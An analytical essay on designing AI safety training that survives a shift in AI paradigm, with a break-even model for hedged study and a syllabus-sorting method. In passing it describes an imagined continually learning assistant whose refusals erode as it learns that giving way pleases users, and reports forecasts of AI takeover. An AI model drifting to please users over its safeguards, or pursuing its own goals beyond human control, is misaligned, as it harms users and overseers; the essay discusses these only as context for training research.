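# Designing AI safety training to survive a change of AI paradigm

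## What a change of AI paradigm is, and how it affects trained researchers

AI safety research tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through misuse, accidents or systems pursuing goals that nobody intended. Most of the field's technical work in 2026 concerns large language models (LLMs), neural networks that developers train first to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, then to follow instructions, reason at length and act as agents. People entering the field learn methods that fit these models. If developers start building their best systems in another way, some of what those people learned will no longer be useful.

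Newcomers usually begin with an introductory course, often part-time, on the main risks and lines of research. Those who want to do technical work may then attend a bootcamp such as ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), where they spend some weeks writing code to build, inspect and test small models. Next come mentored fellowships such as MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pair each fellow with an established researcher for a project lasting a few months. People then take jobs at AI companies, nonprofits, government institutes and universities. As they progress, their daily work tends to depend more on current AI systems.

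An AI paradigm is the dominant way of building the most capable AI systems, together with the assumptions that safety methods make about those systems. A paradigm change happens when another way of building them replaces it and some safety methods no longer apply as a result. A model ten times larger than its predecessor may transform what AI can do, but if the old safety methods still work on it, the paradigm has not changed.

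### Four sizes of change

The smallest change is a new tool. In 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source auditing tool that Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists among the company's safety outputs. Petri uses one AI model to probe another in simulated conversations and a third to grade the transcripts. This made the skill of writing and grading such conversations by hand less valuable, but people who had learned it kept their judgement about what was worth testing. Changes like this reduce the value of tooling, meaning the software libraries, named techniques and working habits tied to current systems.

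The next size of change is a new agenda, meaning a line of safety research with its own question, methods and mentors. Agendas change even while AI systems stay much the same. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, lowered the priority of sparse autoencoders in 2025 after disappointing results. A sparse autoencoder splits a network's internal activity into features that a person can try to read. Skill in training and tuning autoencoders lost value there, but skill in running controlled experiments on a model's internals did not.

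A new training method is a deeper change. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, lists reinforcement learning from human feedback among its landmark discoveries, under 2022. In this method, people's ratings of a model's answers steer its further training. Before this method, users got useful work out of a language model by writing a document that it would plausibly continue in the right way. Afterwards they could simply ask, and much of the skill in writing such prompts became useless within months.

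The largest change is a new kind of system, and the best-described candidate is a model that keeps learning after release. At present a developer trains a model, freezes its weights (the adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned), evaluates it and deploys it, so users get the same model that the evaluators tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes what could happen without the freeze, using an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. CodeBot refuses to write malware when it is released, but every later correction and complaint changes its weights. Many users who push back against a refusal have honest reasons, so CodeBot learns that giving way pleases people, and its refusals weaken over thousands of conversations even though nobody is attacking it. After six months, the evaluators'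 report no longer accurately describes the model in use.

If AI systems kept changing after release, testing a fixed snapshot before release and mapping the circuits inside a model would become much less useful skills. Current interpretability methods, like snapshot tests, need a model that does not change. Alignment training would suffer too, because many techniques for training a model on feedback assume a single static base model, according to the abstract of a keynote talk, *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025). Researchers would keep the knowledge that does not depend on one kind of system, such as probability, optimisation and experimental design. They would need it, because the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative finds no mature theory of what "safe" means for a system that keeps changing.

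The AI paradigm changes when a new kind of system appears, on the scale of CodeBot, but not when researchers adopt new tools or agendas. New training methods count as a paradigm change only when they break assumptions that safety methods rely on.

### Whether work on present systems carries over

In 2018, after a workshop on technical AI safety, the computer scientist Jon Gauthier questioned research on systems somewhat more powerful than those of the day, including how to specify their rewards, prevent unwanted side effects and keep them under control. Researchers justified this work partly by expecting the solutions to help with far more powerful systems later. Gauthier objected that engineers might build those later systems differently.

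Gauthier's example was the city horse. New York had over a hundred thousand horses in the 1890s, and their manure threatened public health. Crossing sweepers cleared paths for pedestrians, carters hauled the waste to designated blocks, and factories turned carcasses into glue. Then electric trolleys and motor vehicles replaced the horses, which ended the manure problem. Cars brought exhaust fumes and new ways for drunk drivers to kill people, and Gauthier thought no planner of the horse era could have foreseen these problems.

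The story shows two ways safety work can fail. The problem can disappear, as the manure problem did, or it can remain while the old solution no longer applies. People feared collisions with runaway horses and now fear collisions with cars, but airbags are nothing like the methods used to stop a bolting horse. Gauthier therefore asked for safety work that holds up whether or not a basic assumption of current AI survives. The assumptions he listed include learning by gradient descent (adjusting a network in many small steps that each reduce its error) and the separation of training from deployment. He guessed that most of them would be obsolete within decades, but admitted that this was intuition.

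Eight years later, both assumptions still hold for the leading models. Others on his list have loosened. For example, an agent that writes and runs its own code isn't limited to a short menu of actions fixed by a designer. This record is only mild evidence against a forecast about decades. But the horse analogy has weaknesses. It is one case, picked because a change did happen, so it doesn't show how common such changes are. New York also needed clean streets for as long as it had horses, so cleaning them was useful even though a change was coming.

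A change of paradigm can make research obsolete without making the researchers obsolete. A manure block is no use to a city of cars, but the person who ran it could learn another job. Gauthier's argument concerns the loss of research, while a training programme has to worry mainly about whether the researchers it trains can adapt.

In 2016, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued for working on present methods, which he called "prosaic" AI alignment. Prosaic AI would reproduce human abilities by using known learning methods on a much larger scale, without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. Christiano put the chance of this above 10%, and argued that safety researchers should give it priority because they could start at once, with systems they could already describe. He also expected any other advanced AI to reuse many of the same techniques. He thought an hour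 of alignment work was perhaps ten times more valuable if powerful AI came within 15 years than if it came later, which favoured working on existing methods.

He offered an upper bound on how much researchers lose by guessing wrong. Suppose each possible design needed a completely different safety approach, and the likeliest design had probability *p*. Researchers who worked only on that design would do useful work with probability *p*. Knowing the answer in advance could then make them at most 1/*p* times as productive, which is four times if *p* is a quarter and ten times if it is a tenth. The benefit of waiting for certainty is therefore limited, but the bound is reassuring only to those who think *p* is fairly large.

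Later events have supported Christiano's view more than Gauthier's. Gauthier had said reward specification would matter only if several assumptions of the time survived. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents using people's choices between pairs of short clips. Five years later, developers used the same basic method to turn language models into chatbots. The safety research had outlasted the systems Christiano's team tested it on. This is a favourable case, though, since gradient descent also survived the transition.

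### Who expects a break, and who does not

Safety researcher Steven Byrnes forecasts the sharpest break from current AI in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He believes that LLMs will never reach superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every domain. He expects a "brain-like" learning algorithm to get there, probably in 5 to 25 years. His evidence is the human cortex, a fairly uniform learning system that invented farming and rocketry with a single design, and that nobody yet understands. He also guesses that such an algorithm could learn from scratch on something like one consumer gaming chip, and that only 0 to 30 person-years of work might separate an interesting prototype from superintelligence. In that case, nobody would have time to retrain after noticing the change. He bases these figures on his own interpretation of what the brain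 computes, without a working algorithm to support them.

*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for work on neural networks, regards LLMs as a dead end and left Meta to build "world models" at his company AMI Labs. World models would learn physical laws and causes, and predict the results of actions. According to *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (IT之家, 2026), LeCun said in Seoul in October 2026 that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours, while no company has a fully self-driving car. He granted that LLMs excel at programming and mathematics, where sequences are easier to predict.

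A third group wants AI to learn from its own trial and error. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) predicted that agents would gain superhuman abilities mainly in this way, with human data in a lesser role. Silver and Sutton have since started companies. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Sutton co-founded Oak Lab, and estimates in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that LLMs amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. In his proposed design, OaK, an agent would set its own sub-problems and learn a skill for each. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, July 2026) reported that Sutton admitted nobody can build it yet and said human-level AI may take 5, 10 or even 20 years.

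These critics do not agree on a successor. In the same talk, Sutton dismissed the idea of world models as low-level physics simulators, which is in some tension with LeCun's emphasis on physical laws. Preparing someone for "the next paradigm" would first require choosing among the proposed successors.

In favor of continuity, Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said that continual learning may be easier than it looks, and his colleague Sholto Douglas, who predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, saw it as a major bottleneck. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander takes a middle position. He gives a breakthrough as big as the LLM perhaps a 25% chance of arriving within about three years, but argues that companies already have the computing power to scale it up at once, so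 progress would continue from where LLMs stopped. He also expects the successor to keep neural networks and probably deep learning, in which case much of what trainees now learn would still be useful.

Much of the dispute is about whether a model with frozen weights can really keep learning. In the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes proposes an experiment, which nobody had yet run, in which a model is trained on text with all linear algebra removed and then given linear algebra textbooks. He predicts that it would fail, because at each step it would have to make sense of eigenvectors from scratch in the limited number of operations that one step allows. A respondent answers that the model could write itself notes that are easier to process in later steps, and that automating AI research may not need so much new learning.

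For safety training, how continual learning is solved matters more than who solves it. If models learn through notes and longer memory, as *Prosaic Continual Learning* expects for 2026 and 2027, an evaluator can read the notes and delete the bad ones. If learning changes the weights instead, evaluators face a case like CodeBot. A paradigm change would still follow even if Amodei is right that continual learning is an easy problem for LLM developers.

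Current methods have meanwhile advanced very quickly. By December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and in November 2026 the Riemann hypothesis was proved with the help of AI. In 2025, Byrnes had cited that problem to show that a simple idea can stay hidden despite fame and a million-dollar prize. His reasoning still holds, but the example now makes it harder to believe that LLMs will be no more than a handy tool in the search for their own successor. Silver and Sutton, quoted in Crouse's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* (2025), warned that knowledge drawn from human data was nearing a limit in mathematics, coding and science. Progress has not stalled, as that warning might have suggested, but developers made these gains partly by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a step in the direction Silver and Sutton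 recommend. LeCun's claim is largely unaffected, because he had already conceded mathematics and code; progress with robots and cars would test it.

The progress of 2026 makes it more likely that AI development will not need a new paradigm. It also means that if there is a successor to present methods, AI systems may help people find it sooner.

### Two errors a programme can make

A programme can train people for AI systems that are later superseded. For example, its graduates might know how to test frozen models and map their circuits, but the leading developers might then stop freezing their models. This error is dangerous because many people would make it together. Byrnes guesses that over 95% of those working on AI safety and governance picture a smooth path from LLMs to superintelligence. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work full-time on iterative alignment, the step-by-step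 correction of current models. Part of the rationale it gives for this work is that LLMs might scale to human-level AI. A change of paradigm would devalue much of the field's training at once and leave few people with relevant experience to teach the rest.

The opposite error is to train people for systems that never arrive. A programme might spend months on brain-like algorithms or Sutton's OaK, while LLMs remain dominant throughout the years when its graduates could have influenced them. Those graduates would have fewer mentors and job openings, and would give less attention to models already in use. The loss is the same if the new system arrives only after the important decisions about AI have been made, or if the programme picks the wrong successor to LLMs. Training for LeCun's world models, for example, gives no special advantage with Silver's reward-driven agents beyond the fundamentals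 that a good LLM course would also teach.

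## Deciding how much protection is worth paying for

A training programme can prepare its trainees for a change of AI paradigm, but this usually takes extra time. Trainees who spend two extra months on statistics and learning theory, for example, start useful safety work two months later. The extra study is a hedge that gives up some value under the current paradigm to keep more value if the paradigm changes. A small calculation shows when the two months are worthwhile.

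### A break-even calculation

Imagine two trainees of equal ability. The specialist learns current methods and goes straight to work. The hedged trainee takes a longer course first, then does the same work just as well. Four numbers describe their prospects:

- *T* is the working horizon, the time during which a trainee's safety work can still affect the outcome.
- λ (lambda) is the yearly rate at which a paradigm change might arrive.
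- *s* is the specialist's retained value, meaning the share of a researcher's usefulness that remains after a paradigm change, before any retraining.
- *h* is the hedged trainee's retained value.

Let λ be 0.1 a year, *h* 0.7 and *s* 0.3. After a change, the hedged trainee would do 70% as much useful work as before, and the specialist 30%. These values are illustrative, and nobody appears to have measured retained value among safety researchers. But the value of λ is close to one informed guess, Scott Alexander's 25% chance of an LLM-sized breakthrough within about three years, which works out at 0.096 a year. A breakthrough of that size would not necessarily break safety methods, though.

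At a constant rate, the chance that a change has arrived by year *t* is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). With λ at 0.1, this chance is 10% after one year, 26% after three and 63% after ten. Adding up the chances over every moment of the horizon gives the expected working time after a change:

*M* = *T* − (1 − e^(−λ*T*))/λ

The term after the minus sign is the expected working time before any change. *M* is an average over all futures, including those in which no change comes and the hedge is useless, so it is much shorter than the horizon.

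In each month after a change, the hedged trainee does *h* − *s* more work than the specialist. The expected gain over the whole horizon is *M*(*h* − *s*) months of ordinary work. Extra preparation delays the trainee's work, so it is worthwhile if the delay is shorter than *M*(*h* − *s*) months.

With a three-year horizon, *M* is 4.9 months. Multiplying by 0.4, the gap between 0.7 and 0.3, gives a justified delay of about 2 months. With a ten-year horizon, *M* is 44 months and the justified delay is about 18 months. A one-year horizon justifies only a week. The ten-year horizon is a little over three times as long as the three-year one but justifies nine times the delay, because a longer horizon makes a change more likely and leaves more time to work after it. For short horizons, *M* is roughly λ*T*²/2, so doubling the horizon almost quadruples the value of the hedge.

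The result also depends on the rate. If λ were 0.3 instead of 0.1, a three-year horizon would justify about 5 months of delay.

### When later work matters more

The calculation so far treats a month of full-strength work as equally important before and after the change, but it may not be. If Steven Byrnes is right that LLMs will never reach superintelligence and a brain-like successor will, the work that matters most will come after the change, when few people know how to do it. If work after the change is *w* times as important as work before it, the justified delay becomes *wM*(*h* − *s*). With *w* = 3, the delay triples to about 6 months over a three-year horizon and 53 months over a ten-year one.

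The 53-month figure should be reduced to about 45 months, because someone who studies for more than four years may still be in class when the change arrives and would then miss some of the work that counts triple. This correction is negligible for delays of a few months.

There is also a case for a weight below 1. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's hope that AI systems will work out how to align superintelligence during a rapid burst of AI-driven research. If so, much depends on whether people can trust the systems doing that research, which may well be descended from current LLMs. Work on present systems would then also protect whatever comes after them.

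### Letting the specialist catch up

The calculation unrealistically assumes that the specialist stays at 0.3 permanently, and this assumption matters more than the choice of weight. In practice, a person whose methods stop working will study the new ones.

Suppose a specialist needs three months after a change to catch up with the hedged trainee. The hedge now helps only during those three months, and only if a change comes. Over three years it is worth at most 0.26 × 3 × 0.4 = 0.31 months, or about nine days. The true value is a little lower, since the change might come with less than three months left and the specialist would improve gradually. If retraining took up all the specialist's time, so that *s* fell to zero for three months, the hedge would still be worth only about 17 days.

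The table shows the longest delay that a hedge would justify under the same illustrative values, if work before and after the change counts equally. In the last two columns, the specialist stays at 0.3 until the catch-up period ends.

| Working horizon | Chance of a change | Specialist never catches up | Catches up in 12 months | Catches up in 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | 7 days | 7 days | 3 days |
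| 3 years | 26% | 2 months | 1.1 months | 9 days |
| 5 years | 39% | 5 months | 1.7 months | 14 days |
| 10 years | 63% | 18 months | 2.9 months | 23 days |

Retraining reduces the ten-year figure from 18 months to 23 days because the gain stops after a fixed period instead of continuing for as long as the person works after the change. With retraining, a longer horizon helps only by making a change more likely.

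Retraining speed also limits how much a hedge can be worth, whatever the horizon and the rate. Even if a paradigm change were certain, a hedge against three months of catching up would be worth at most 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 months, or 3.6 months if later work counted triple. People can agree on this limit even if they disagree about when AI will transform the world or whether LLMs will last. A programme designer should therefore estimate catch-up time before trying to forecast anything else.

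### How quickly people become useful

The best available evidence on catch-up time is indirect and concerns how long newcomers take to start contributing. Asya Bergal, who works at the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), argues in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) for more spending and effort on bringing people into the field. The argument starts from the claim that someone who uses a little time to bring an equally talented friend into safety work for life nearly doubles their own lifetime impact. Bergal's team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, and its grantees include MATS.

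The multiplier from recruiting a friend depends on the working horizon, as the hedge does, because the friend needs time to do enough work to justify the effort. A commenter asked whether short timelines therefore favour direct work. The reply was that many people, including some university students, had started doing useful work less than a year after first getting involved. On this view, short timelines are mainly a reason against outreach to much younger groups, such as high-school students, though another commenter had seen some of these students become useful within a year too.

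These are impressions from people close to the programmes, who see more of the successes than of the people who drift away. In 2023, 60% of respondents to Bergal's survey named a programme or organisation that the team funded among the four biggest influences on their careers. This doesn't settle the matter, because it concerns influence rather than speed and because, as Bergal warns, the team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through the organisations it was asking about.

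Some of the careers that Bergal describes give a better idea of how quickly people can move into safety work. Max Nadeau had three weeks to learn the material of a machine learning bootcamp at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, before helping to teach it, and the job led to an internship there. Marius Hobbhahn began safety research on the side in 2022, joined MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Bergal admits to choosing favourable examples, and both men had relevant experience. Nadeau already had practical machine learning skills, and Hobbhahn had a master's degree and part of a doctorate in the subject. In that respect they resemble a specialist after a paradigm change, who would still know the fundamentals but need new tools.

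Unlike such a specialist, they had people to learn from. Redwood had already written its bootcamp, and Hobbhahn had a mentor, Evan Hubinger. The first researchers to retrain after a paradigm change might find no course and no experienced mentor, and for part of their catch-up time they would have to wait for somebody to work out what to teach. For them, the 12-month column of the table seems a safer guide than the 3-month one. Later groups could move faster, and AI tutors and coding agents may shorten the wait for everyone if they work well on the new kind of system.

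### Newcomers who may never catch up

A more pessimistic commenter in the same discussion guessed that perhaps half of those who start seriously studying or working on AI safety in the following year would always be worse at research than frontier AI systems. They expected AI to outperform top experts by 2028, and would already have put less effort into the earliest stages of recruitment.

In the model, such people have a research horizon of almost zero, so no hedge can help them. Adding six months of fundamentals to their training would only delay them. For a newcomer near the borderline, long preparation could use up the time in which they might have contributed.

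Commenters disagreed about how much this matters. One replied that very little of the impact of people in AI safety comes from their research, while most comes from helping others understand the risks and some from building tools that help nations or companies coordinate. This commenter also saw no need for five years of research experience, since AI models now fill many gaps in a newcomer's knowledge. The first commenter answered that people who can't contribute to research also find it harder to attract mentors and collaborators, but conceded that the argument applies much less to policy and communications. The first commenter added that even the job of managing a group of AI agents might soon go to another agent, unless the human had some minimum of context on AI safety.

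The exchange supports using different time horizons for different trainees. A future policy adviser may have useful work to do long after AI systems have taken over most technical experiments. For an aspiring research engineer, the months just after training may be the most valuable, so a delay would do more harm.

### How soon AI could take over the research

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates tasks by how long they take skilled humans, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon, which is different from a researcher's working horizon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon on largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth each year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November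 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

The trend seems more reliable than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long humans need. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At METR's rate of progress, that is about four months of growth, too little to alter most training plans.

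Models did worse when success was hard to check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. So a researcher who is good at deciding what to test may stay useful longer than one who mainly writes code for experiments.

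METR also examined how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's main finding that the company's AI capabilities have advanced at about twice their earlier pace since October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explains most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and researchers at both organisations remain unsure how to interpret it.

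If the finding is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. Capabilities depend on computing power as well as algorithms, so doubling overall progress through software alone means improving algorithms perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter about equally, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in algorithms, or four to nine times. The easy ideas also run out sooner, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

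Acceleration of this kind would shorten the working horizon in the break-even calculation, and it could raise the rate of paradigm change, because AI systems would help search for new paradigms. If everything in AI moved four times as fast, a ten-year horizon with a rate of 0.1 a year would become a 2.5-year horizon with a rate of 0.4. The chance of a change within the horizon would still be 63%, but the justified delay would fall from 18 months to a little over 4, even for specialists who never retrain. A programme would need to teach the same fundamentals in a quarter of the time to stay within that limit.

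### Forecasts of the next few years

Based on METR's report, all of the AI Futures Project's forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without AI. Someone who begins a year-long course in early 2027 could therefore have almost no time afterwards for ordinary research in an AI company.

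Christiano warns about control of AI as well as jobs. Opening the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he described a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, gives his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. At the same event, Geoffrey Hinton said that superintelligence was closer than expected (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Christiano told Patel that the takeover risk over the next year was nearer 10% than 1%, and that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow. His three-year estimate of takeover risk is near 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026).

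Even if the risk within three years is 50%, work continues in the other half of cases and training decisions made now still have effects, so the horizon is not three years for everyone. Christiano's forecasts also depend on what developers do. A deliberate slowdown would lengthen the horizon and make hedging more attractive.

The AI Futures Project's record is a reason for caution about exact dates. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 in about three months. Later that year he gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, then moved his estimate to 2027 because of METR's report. Forecasts that shift by a year or more within months are a poor basis for fixing a syllabus. The group has also overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading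 AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI had progressed in 2025 at about 65% of the pace in their earlier scenario, and they later raised the figure to about 75%.

### Reasons to expect a longer horizon

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the most direct case for slower change. It compares task lengths extrapolated from METR's benchmark with data that OpenAI and Google released about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's for the same models. Real work is messier than benchmark tasks, which need answers that a machine can grade.

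How much extra time this implies depends on how fast task lengths in real work grow. If they doubled as fast as METR's, a gap of 33 to 41 times would mean a delay of about a year and a half. Naam argues that they grow much more slowly and that the gap is widening, which would make the delay considerably longer. But Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, the company where METR found the strong acceleration, because Anthropic has not released comparable details.

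Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but is less sure that superintelligence will quickly follow. Progress has already doubled without running into a shortage of computing power for experiments, which rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. A shortage could still slow progress later, in which case human safety researchers might spend years directing and checking automated research after AI can do most of their former tasks. If human-level AI takes 5, 10 or even 20 years to arrive, as Richard Sutton guesses, they would have even more time.

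### Choosing a delay under uncertainty

A programme designer can't know which of these forecasts is right, and so should average the delays that each horizon would justify, weighted by probability, rather than use only the most likely horizon. Suppose a designer gives an 80% chance to a three-year horizon and a 20% chance to a ten-year one. If specialists never caught up, the justified delay would be 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 17.7, or about 5 months, and more than two thirds of it would come from the ten-year case. A modest chance of a long horizon can thus justify a fairly large hedge. If catching up took 12 months, the justified delay would be about six weeks, and if it took 3 months, about 12 days.

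Based on those last figures, days or a few weeks of extra preparation, rather than a semester, seems a sensible starting point for most trainees. A longer delay is justified only if there is a specific reason to think that retraining would be slow or that later work would be far more important.

Several things missing from the model could change this advice. One is the option to add protection after starting work. A graduate who takes a job now and finds in two years that the horizon is long can study fundamentals then, knowing more about which ones matter. This favours a shorter initial delay.

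The model also assumes that hedging does not reduce productivity after the course ends. If the hedged trainee were even 5% less productive under the current paradigm, perhaps from having less practice with its tools, the loss over a three-year horizon would be 1.6 months. That would cancel most of the 2-month benefit in the case without retraining and far exceed the nine-day benefit in the case with it. But some broad knowledge makes people better at present work, so it is worth learning whatever happens to the AI paradigm, and the time spent learning it should not count as time spent on protection.

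The model also simplifies by assuming a constant rate of paradigm change. Byrnes expects his brain-like successor in 5 to 25 years. If it were equally likely to arrive at any point in that range, a hedge would be worthless over a three-year horizon. Over ten years, it would justify about 3 months of delay instead of 18, even for specialists who never catch up. The model leaves out the possibility of a second paradigm change, which could make a specialist retrain twice.

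The model's largest omission is that a paradigm change would affect everyone at once. It compares two isolated trainees, but a hedged researcher could also help others retrain. Suppose one wrote the first good course on the new systems, and it cut 20 specialists' catch-up time by three months each. With the same gap of 0.4, they would gain 24 months of work in total. After allowing for the 26% chance of a change within three years, the expected gain would be about six months, compared with nine days for the hedged researcher's own work. That gain would shrink quickly as more people prepared for the same role, since the field needs only a few people to write its first courses. A programme could therefore give most trainees a light hedge and fund much longer preparation for a few who are likely to teach the rest.

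## Choosing what to teach: fundamentals or current tools

For most trainees, a sensible hedge against a paradigm change takes days or a few weeks of extra preparation. A programme has to decide how to fill that time and how to divide the rest of the course, where teaching a software library leaves less time for statistics. It needs to cover both fundamentals and current tools, because graduates who knew only fundamentals couldn't do most of the jobs on offer, and those who knew only current tools would have little left to use if the tools were abandoned. The useful decisions are therefore about individual items on the syllabus.

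### Sorting a syllabus item by item

A programme designer can ask three questions about each item.

1. What does it assume about AI systems? The designer can imagine using it on a model whose weights keep changing, like CodeBot, on an agent that learns by trial and error, as Silver and Sutton propose, and on a brain-like algorithm of the kind Byrnes expects. An item that would help with all of them is a strong hedge.
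2. How long does it take to learn alone? Former trainees can estimate this, or a few newcomers can record their hours. Teaching saves the difference between this time and the time the course needs.
3. How soon does a trainee need it to be employable? Some skills come up in job interviews, others in the first months of work, and some hardly ever.

The course can leave out an item that hardly any safety job requires, however well it would survive a paradigm change. An item that trainees need soon should get class time if they would be slow to learn it on their own. If they could learn it in a few days, good notes and an exercise are enough. When two items compete for the same hours, the designer should prefer the one that assumes less about AI systems. Time for anything trainees won't need until later has to come out of the small hedging budget, so such items should be useful for nearly every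 system the designer can imagine.

The table applies this procedure to eight items that a technical course might include.

| Item | What must stay true of AI systems | Time to learn alone | When a trainee needs it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear algebra | Nothing | Months from scratch, days to refresh | Before the course | Require it for entry |
| Statistics and experimental design | Nothing | Weeks | First research project | Class time |
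| Backpropagation | They learn by gradient descent | Hours to days | Early in the course | One exercise, from scratch |
| Building a transformer | They keep this type of network | Hours to days | Before work on model internals | A day or two of class time |
| Reinforcement learning | They learn from rewards | About three weeks | Jobs that involve training models | The largest share of class time |
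| Linear probes | Their internal activity stays readable | A day or two | On joining an interpretability project | Optional exercise |
| Designing an evaluation | People can test their behaviour | Weeks, with feedback | First evaluation job | Class time |
| Inspect | They run through software that Inspect supports | Days | First week of an evaluation job | Notes and self-study |

Backpropagation calculates how each weight in a network contributes to the network's error. A transformer is the type of network used in LLMs. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's internal activity. Inspect is the UK AI Security Institute's software library for running evaluations.

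The times are rough estimates. In *ARENA learning experience*, ziyuewang25 logged about two hours on backpropagation and three on building a transformer, but skipped parts of both. In *New ARENA material*, ARENA's founder, Callum McDougall (2026), allows one or two days for each new set of exercises, including the one on linear probes. The figure for reinforcement learning comes from surveys of ARENA's participants. The other times are judgements that a programme should replace with its own records.

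How long it takes to learn linear algebra depends on how deeply someone needs to know it. In *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, Kaieda (2026) worked through some of the interpretability exercises alone and found that being able to explain in words what a matrix product does was enough. Kaieda mostly got stuck following the shapes of arrays as the code rearranged them. John Wentworth, who does theoretical work, read three textbooks and took four courses before he felt he had learned the subject well (*Study Guide*, 2021). An entry requirement should specify the level needed, or applicants may spend months on proofs that the course never uses.

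The skill of building a transformer may not outlast the current paradigm, since a brain-like successor might contain nothing similar. It still gets class time because so much present work depends on it. A course designer should split topics finely. For example, courses tend to teach evaluation design together with Inspect, a software library for running evaluations. Someone who knows how to choose a fair baseline can learn another library in days, but knowing only the library may lead to precise measurements of the wrong thing.

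### Testing the procedure on old syllabuses

A good sorting procedure should pick out the parts of an old syllabus that people still use. The oldest useful test is *AI safety syllabus* (Leike, 2016), a reading list hosted by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Leike wrote it for mathematics and computer science students planning their degrees, and for people moving in from other fields. It covers machine learning, statistics, reinforcement learning, deep learning, classical AI, game theory and philosophy. More distant topics include formal logic, the theory of computation and formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying hardware and software). In April 2024, 80,000 Hours added a note that the field had progressed substantially since the syllabus was written, and pointed readers to newer courses.

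ARENA 8.0, held in London in May and June 2026, is a convenient modern comparison. According to ARENA, it began with an optional week on neural networks. Participants then spent a week each on transformers and interpretability, reinforcement learning, and LLM evaluations, followed by a week on their own projects.

ARENA still teaches much of what was on Leike's list. Leike recommended Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning, and ARENA's participants still learn the theory it explains, including the Bellman equations, which relate the value of a situation to the value of those that may follow it. They also learn how networks improve by gradient descent. ARENA does not teach classical planning, game theory, formal logic, formal methods or recurrent networks, although Leike credited recurrent and convolutional networks with what were then recent breakthroughs. The main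 additions are transformers, which appeared the year after Leike wrote, and methods for studying, training and testing language models.

In 2016, judging each item only by what it assumed about AI systems would have poorly predicted which would stay useful. Formal logic would have ranked near the top because it assumes nothing about neural networks. Deep learning would have looked fragile, and Leike warned that its textbooks were likely to become obsolete quickly. Ten years later, nearly all technical safety work is based on deep learning, and most people entering the field never need a course in logic.

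Asking about employability corrects this error, but partly with hindsight. In 2016 a larger share of AI safety research was mathematical theory, and Leike pointed students to workshops and research agendas of that kind. A designer who asked then what employers wanted could reasonably have kept formal logic. The comparison is also uneven because Leike was planning whole degrees, while ARENA lasts five weeks. A short engineering course might leave out game theory even if some people in AI safety need it.

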